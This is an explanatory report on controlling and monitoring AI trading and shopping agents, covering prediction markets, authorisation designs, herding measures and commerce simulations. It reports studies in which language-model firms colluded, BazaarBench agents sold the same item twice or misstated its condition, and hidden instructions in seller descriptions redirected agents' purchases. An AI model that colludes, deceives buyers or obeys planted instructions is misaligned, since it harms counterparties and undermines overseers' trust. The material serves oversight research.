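An operator who runs a model on its own computers can reproduce the model's output more reliably. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which fixed settings reproduced more than 98% of a model's output exactly, and another in which fixed hardware reproduced all of it. Rerunning a vendor's hosted model a month later could test a different version.

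Records that agree with each other can still be incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the first step from the records of 48 runs, and the records of repeated runs still matched perfectly because each was missing the same step. Comparing the records with a second log, kept by the program that carried out the steps, revealed all 48 deletions. An operator should therefore keep at least one log that neither the agent nor its usual recording software can change.

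### Controls on a single agent

Public, an American investing app, began offering agents for Kalshi contracts in September 2026. A customer tells a chatbot what to do, and the chatbot turns the request into a visual plan (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Once the customer approves the plan, it runs as fixed code and can't trade outside the chosen conditions. The language model therefore helps write a fixed-rule bot but doesn't choose the trades itself.

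By reviewing an agent's plan before approving it, a customer can catch a misunderstanding before it costs money. If a Yes contract costs 60 cents, "buy if the odds fall 10%" could mean buying at 54 cents or at 50, and a clear plan would show which. But the customer approves the plan only once. Under Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement*, the company doesn't notify customers before each trade and can't reverse trades, and customers must monitor their own agents.

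The fixed plan also prevents the agent from using judgement later. Suppose a customer approves a plan to buy Yes on an interest-rate cut if the price falls below 40 cents. An inflation report then makes a cut very unlikely, and the price drops to 15 cents. The code buys anyway, while an LLM agent might have read the report and decided not to buy.

Prediction Arena gave its models much more freedom inside a closed environment. No model could borrow or move money out of its account, and the program rejected requests for any tool other than the exchange, web search and notes. An agent under these limits can't email a rival about prices, publish a false story or buy bitcoin to influence a settlement, although it can still read false stories published by others.

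The 15% cap on each market limits losses from overconfidence. In the earlier Kelly rule example, it would cut both traders' stakes to 15% of the account, reducing the loss for a trader whose forecast is wrong but also the profit for one whose forecast is right. But an agent could still put 14% into each of seven cities' temperature contracts and lose nearly everything in one heatwave. Zhang and colleagues' models lost 16–31% on Kalshi even with all these controls in place.

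In the design by Gong and colleagues, the agent can only propose an order, and a separate program decides whether to authorise it. The program checks the agent's identity, what its owner has allowed, which limits apply and whether a person needs to approve. If these requirements are met, it issues a single-use code that is valid only for that exact order and expires at a set time.

Suppose the limit is $400 and the agent proposes to buy 500 contracts at 60 cents. If malicious text later changes the order to 5,000 contracts, the code no longer matches and the order fails. Sending the original order twice also fails, because the first purchase uses up the code.

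The researchers tried 36 forbidden actions, such as reusing an approval or changing the recipient of a payment. All 36 succeeded when nothing checked the agent, 20 succeeded when the agent's own software made some common checks, and none succeeded with the separate program. All three designs allowed the eight valid actions. The test did not use a language model, and the results follow almost directly from which checks each design included. They show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often a real agent would attempt something forbidden.

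Separate authorisation slows trading. *SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents that buy and sell, warns that safeguards such as narrowly limited credentials and multiple signatures may be too slow for high-frequency trading. A market maker that had to wait for permission to withdraw an old quote could lose money to a faster trader. Letting cancellations skip the check would remove much of this risk, since cancelling an order spends no money. Gong and colleagues' design also blocks trading if the checking program fails, so the agent might be unable to sell a losing position unless the operator has prepared a manual backup.

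| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Freedom it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's approved plan | Trades outside the plan | The plan is bad, or events overtake it | Judgement after approval |
| Prediction Arena's containment | Losses beyond the account, large bets on one market, use of other tools | Related bets fail together, or small losses add up | Large bets on the best opportunities |
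| Gong and colleagues' authorisation | Orders that are altered, repeated or over the limit | The order is within the limits but unwise | Speed, and trading while the checks are down |

An operator could combine the three by approving a strategy, limiting the account it uses and checking every order separately.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe market

Even that combination would not prevent failures that arise between agents. Suppose 1,000 operators each give an agent $10,000 and cap each market at 15%. If all the agents misread the same announcement, they can put $1.5 million into one contract without any agent exceeding its limit. Market makers that hold back from competing would also pass the checks, because a wide quote is a valid order. Ren and colleagues cite a simulation of lending in which every agent passed its own fairness check while the agents as a group disadvantaged some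 borrowers.

Controls that customers approve separately can cause their agents to act together. If thousands of Public's customers each take the sensible precaution of approving a rule to sell Yes contracts when the price drops below 40 cents, a brief fall to 39 cents would trigger all their sales at once and push the price lower.

### Disclosing models and identifying agents

Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider requiring operators to disclose which model an agent uses. A platform could ask for this when it gives an agent access to its market. It could then see, for example, that agents running one model held 60% of the Yes contracts on an election, and look for a shared error before the price misled anyone.

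The name of the model behind each agent is only a rough guide to how independent the agents are of one another. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, while copies of one model with different instructions can disagree. A vendor's update could also change thousands of agents at once without any operator filing a new disclosure. The name would be most useful when combined with records of the agents' trades.

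Operators may reasonably object that their choice of model is a trade secret. Publishing it would also tell an attacker which model to test false stories on. A venue could avoid most of this harm by keeping individual disclosures confidential and publishing only totals. Stopping an operator from naming the wrong model would be harder. The venue could rerun saved inputs on the named model and compare the output, but this check would work only if the operator supplied genuine inputs and the model's output was reproducible.

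Identifying agents is more practical, at least on venues that already verify their customers' identities. Gong and colleagues give every running agent a permanent identifier and separately record the person responsible for it. If one operator ran five market makers, the venue would see five agents with one owner instead of five apparent competitors. It could also prevent accidental trades between them. Kalshi could add such identifiers to its existing accounts, and the federal rule on identity data that takes effect in January would help investigators follow owners across US exchanges. Polymarket's international venue would first need to verify who owns its wallets.

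People who want to hide would look for a venue with weaker checks. According to Katten's *Classified Intel, Crypto and a Special Forces Sergeant*, prosecutors say Van Dyke tried to open an account at a regulated US exchange, failed, and then used a virtual private network to reach an overseas market. An operator could also retire an agent with a suspicious history and register the same software under a new name. Linking agents to a verified owner makes re-registering less useful, though the operator could still use someone else's identity.

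Identification does not require operators to give the exchange every prompt and private document. An operator could keep the full record of a decision and attach to the order only a hash, a short code computed from the record. Any later change to the record would produce a different hash. The data firm Dune lists a 32-byte metadata field in Polymarket's signed orders, which could hold a standard hash. If Polymarket allowed this use, an investigator could check whether the record had changed since the trade. The hash would not prove that the record was true or complete.

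### Monitoring the whole market

Begin and colleagues also propose that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters, the measure of independence introduced earlier. A platform would have to infer each agent's forecast from its trades, since an order to buy at 60 cents shows only that the agent values the contract at more than that. The platform would also need many resolved questions and a way to tell shared mistakes from shared bad luck.

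A minimum effective number would be a bad rule because an operator could meet it by making an agent more erratic. When Begin and colleagues raised the randomness setting of their Llama agents from 0.7 to 1.5, the effective number of a group of ten rose from 1.5 to 3.4, but the agents' accuracy fell from 69.5% to 61.9%. A venue should therefore treat a low effective number as a reason to investigate, and track accuracy alongside it.

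A venue can compute herding measures from stock-market research using only trade records. The measure that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced in 1992 compares the share of traders buying an asset with the usual share, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If 100 agents trade a contract and 80 of them buy, when half normally would, the gap is 30 percentage points. Chance accounts for about 4 of those points, which leaves 26. A correct response to real news could produce the same result, so the venue would still need to find out what the agents had read.

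A supervisor can also penalise agents for what they do to the market. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation in which two language-model firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and could collude by dividing the products between them. They colluded severely in half of the 90 runs without supervision. Banning collusion in their instructions had no reliable effect. When a separate program monitored the market and imposed published penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

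The result supports outside enforcement over written instructions, but prediction markets would be harder to police. The simulation had two known firms and a clear sign of collusion. On Polymarket, market makers might set a wide spread only to cover their losses to insiders, and fining them for it would drive them away and leave everyone else with worse prices.

Language models could help review the large number of trades, but they are not yet dependable monitors. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which models relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. Removing the names lowered a standard detection score by 8 to 18 points, and a simpler statistical program did better than the models.

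Venues are best placed to run this surveillance because they see every offer and cancellation, and often the customer's identity. But they earn fees from the trading they would have to restrict, and each sees only its own market. Kalshi can't see an agent's Polymarket account, and neither venue can see who is buying bitcoin on Binance just before a contract settles. The CFTC could combine records from US exchanges, but would need overseas venues to cooperate. Independent researchers could do part of the work with Polymarket's public trades.

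Evasion is a much stronger objection to using these proposals against manipulation than against shared errors. A manipulator has a strong incentive to lie about its model and hide its wallets, whereas an operator whose agent makes the same mistake as a thousand others is losing money and would usually want to know. A venue could therefore start with voluntary, confidential disclosure and tell operators when their agents' trades look unusually alike. It would need to time the warning carefully, because if a thousand agents all sold on receiving it, they would create a new rush in the other direction.

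## How far lessons from event markets apply to other AI agents

The case for treating event markets as an early test of multi-agent risk rests on four premises:

1. Agents with different operators affect one another there.
2. Researchers can observe the resulting failures.
3. The same mechanisms will arise wherever agents buy, sell and negotiate.
4. Oversight that works or fails in event markets will do the same elsewhere.

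A finding can be useful even if some of these are false. For example, researchers could use a problem found on Polymarket to decide what to test in a shopping service, even if Polymarket's remedy would not work there.

### Interaction between language models and simpler bots

Programs in an event market affect one another, at least by moving prices that the others react to. But most of them may be fixed-rule bots, and trading records don't show which ones use language models. No published study appears to have shown that language-model agents run by different operators change one another's trades on Kalshi or Polymarket.

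This objection matters more for some lessons than for others. A race to take an outdated offer, or a wave of sales triggered when a price falls below 40 cents, works the same way whether a script or a language model places the orders. Lessons about speed and shared triggers therefore apply to any software that reacts to the same numbers. But a bot that reads only prices can't misread an article, be misled by a planted story or propose a cartel by email. So far, the evidence on those risks comes mostly from experiments, with little from live event markets.

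### Telling harm from ordinary losses

Harm in an event market is easier to observe across thousands of trades than in any one of them, because losing money is normal. If an agent loses $400, the cause could be bad luck, a better-informed rival, a manipulated settlement or market makers who collude on a wide spread. Researchers have made the most progress when they could compare trading under different rules. For example, the signs of late manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts disappeared after the platform changed how the contracts settled.

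In other markets, people may not notice that they got a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which Claude agents traded belongings for 69 employees without needing their approval for each deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

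For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike for $38. Still, people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Anthropic could measure the disadvantage only because it had sold the same items several times. A trader on Kalshi can compare a purchase with the public price, but someone who sells a used bike once has no such price to check.

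Some failures in commerce are easier to define than a bad trade but just as hard to detect from sales records. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand marketplaces with 100 agents each. After 30 simulated days, they put one of five models in charge of 20 agents for another week and compared what the agents promised with what they owned. All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, although the instructions told agents to list only their own items and describe them truthfully. Adding sales targets and deadlines increased these attempts from 71 to 107, while agreed deals rose by only about a third.

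The researchers also told agents to exploit other traders. The share of the tested sellers' deals that went through with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15% to 33%. But the platform's overall completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%, so a supervisor who checked only whether deals were completed would have noticed little.

The simulation didn't include disputes after delivery, which would probably stop some of these sales. Exploiting others raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent. When the researchers assumed that buyers who inspected an item would detect these problems and refuse it, exploitation raised earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18.

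Event markets could not have revealed this problem, because the venue holds the money behind every contract and an agent can't sell the same contract to two buyers. A good record on Kalshi would not show that an agent can keep track of its promises in a marketplace without that protection.

### Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's experiments with buying and selling agents provide a more direct test of whether the same mechanisms arise in commerce. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated markets for restaurants and contractors with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. An agent for each customer searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received offers and paid for one. The customer's benefit from a purchase was

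*V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the request met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and values this at $22. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant leaves the customer $12 better off. Paying $8 at one without live music leaves the customer $8 worse off.

When the agents received a list of the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and third offers almost never did in most tests. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. This bias harms customers only when a later offer is better, but it gives businesses a reason to spend money on faster replies instead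 of lower prices.

Being fast is also profitable in event markets, but there the profit comes from trading against makers' outdated offers. An ordinary buyer still gets the lowest price in the order book, however late that offer arrived. The simulated marketplace did not sort offers by price, so each customer's agent had to compare them itself, which it usually failed to do.

The remedies therefore differ. Holding a taker's order for one second protects makers on Polymarket, but it would not make a shopping agent compare restaurants. A marketplace could instead collect offers for a minute and present them together. This resembles the frequent batch auctions Aldridge describes, in which an exchange treats all orders arriving within a short interval as simultaneous.

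More choice also made the agents' decisions worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These results weaken the reassuring lesson from event markets that a newcomer can break a cartel by undercutting it, because the newcomer may make no sales if shopping agents accept the first offer.

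Manipulation through false information carries over more directly, because it depends on how a model reads text rather than how the market works. Some businesses in the simulation advertised invented awards or hid instructions in their descriptions telling agents to choose them. Businesses that hid instructions often received every payment from GPT-4o and two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Newer models have replaced these, so the size of the effects may have changed. The agents also didn't learn from earlier purchases, whereas in a real market a restaurant that lied about an award might lose customers once they found out.

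### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden fall in US share prices, most of which reversed within half an hour. According to the regulators' account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

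High-frequency traders and others initially bought many of these contracts. But between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency traders mostly passed the same contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At a rate of 9%, that volume would call for about 2,400 more sales by the fund's program, although the fast traders had absorbed almost nothing. The program based its sales on trading volume, which at that moment was a poor sign of how much more selling the market could take.

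By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and the E-mini's price stabilised when trading resumed. But arbitrageurs had already spread the fall to shares by buying cheap futures and selling the matching stocks. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

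The crash supports the claim that interactions between programs can cause failures in much larger markets. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' usual pattern of trading did not change as prices fell, so watching them on an ordinary day would not have revealed a worrying change in behaviour. Scale was part of the problem. The fund wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, but the combined net holdings of the traders who normally bridged gaps between buyers and sellers never exceeded 6,000.

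However, the E-mini traded through an order book, as event contracts do, so the crash is better evidence about other exchanges than about shops. It also happened without language models. Event markets may therefore add little to what regulators already knew about fixed-rule bots. They would add more if researchers could identify the language-model agents and study how those agents interact.

### Markets without a final answer

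Event contracts end on a fixed date with an official answer, which makes mistakes easier to measure and rewards traders who correct them. Ross and colleagues chose a simulated financial market because it similarly let them compare prices with a known true value. They call it an open question whether the same dynamics arise in other settings.

Most purchases are never officially judged right or wrong. Suppose thousands of shopping agents believe a restaurant's false claim to have won an award. A competitor may have a reason to expose the lie, but nobody can buy a contract that pays when the truth comes out, so the error could persist for months. Event markets can still help show how agents come to share a mistake, but outside those markets others will probably be slower to correct it.

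### Agents that shop for people

Consumer agents can now make purchases, although a person still approves each one. OpenAI's Dots are assistants that look for useful tasks without waiting for a request. In December 2026, OpenAI extended them to its cheaper Plus plan and gave Plus users in the US access to a payment feature called Wallet (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Users review the items and the total, then approve the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Dots that buy this way are not trading agents as defined earlier, but OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

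Approval can stop an agent from buying the wrong item or spending too much, but it doesn't help much with the bias towards first offers. If the first seller to reply charges $60 and a slower one would have charged $50, the user sees the right item and an accurate total, but not the missed offer.

Approval also doesn't prevent problems that arise when many agents do the same reasonable thing. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a TV its user bought a few weeks ago. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. Suppose the shop sold 1,000 of these TVs and 50 buyers would have noticed the price cut themselves. Refunding those 50 would cost the shop $15,000. If all 1,000 buyers had agents and approved the requests, refunds would cost $300,000, and the shop might end the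 policy or stop cutting prices, even though each request was legitimate.

### Whether oversight carries over

Anyone can read the trades on Polymarket's international venue, while most sales records are private. Success at detecting manipulation on Polymarket could therefore overstate how well supervisors would do elsewhere. The flash crash shows that records can be useful without being public. Regulators could see which accounts bought and sold in every E-mini trade, although the public could not. But all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so one set of records covered the whole market. Shopping agents buy from many separate businesses, and a card network might see their payments but not the offers they rejected or never requested.

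The company that runs the agents may be best placed to monitor them, since it could record their searches and messages as well as their purchases. In event markets, the venue is usually better placed because it sees every operator's orders. An agent company would see only its own customers' agents, and it might not want to publicise their mistakes.

Lessons about failures of oversight probably apply to other AI agents better than lessons about successes. If supervisors miss a shared error even with Polymarket's public records, they will usually find such errors harder to detect with less information. But commerce has some protections that event markets lack. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that purchases keep the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, so a customer may be able to recover money from a dishonest seller. Some retailers also ban AI agents.

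Limits on a single agent depend least on the type of market. A spending cap or a separate program that checks each payment works in an online shop as it does on Kalshi. Remedies that change how a whole market operates need new tests in other settings, because a rule that works on Polymarket may not work in a shop. In 2010, the futures price began to recover after the five-second pause, but some individual shares kept falling. A rule can have different effects even within one stock exchange. Aldridge cites research on Taiwan's exchange, which replaced frequent batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020. Prices became more accurate for small and medium-sized companies, with little change for large ones, while individual investors in smaller stocks lost more.
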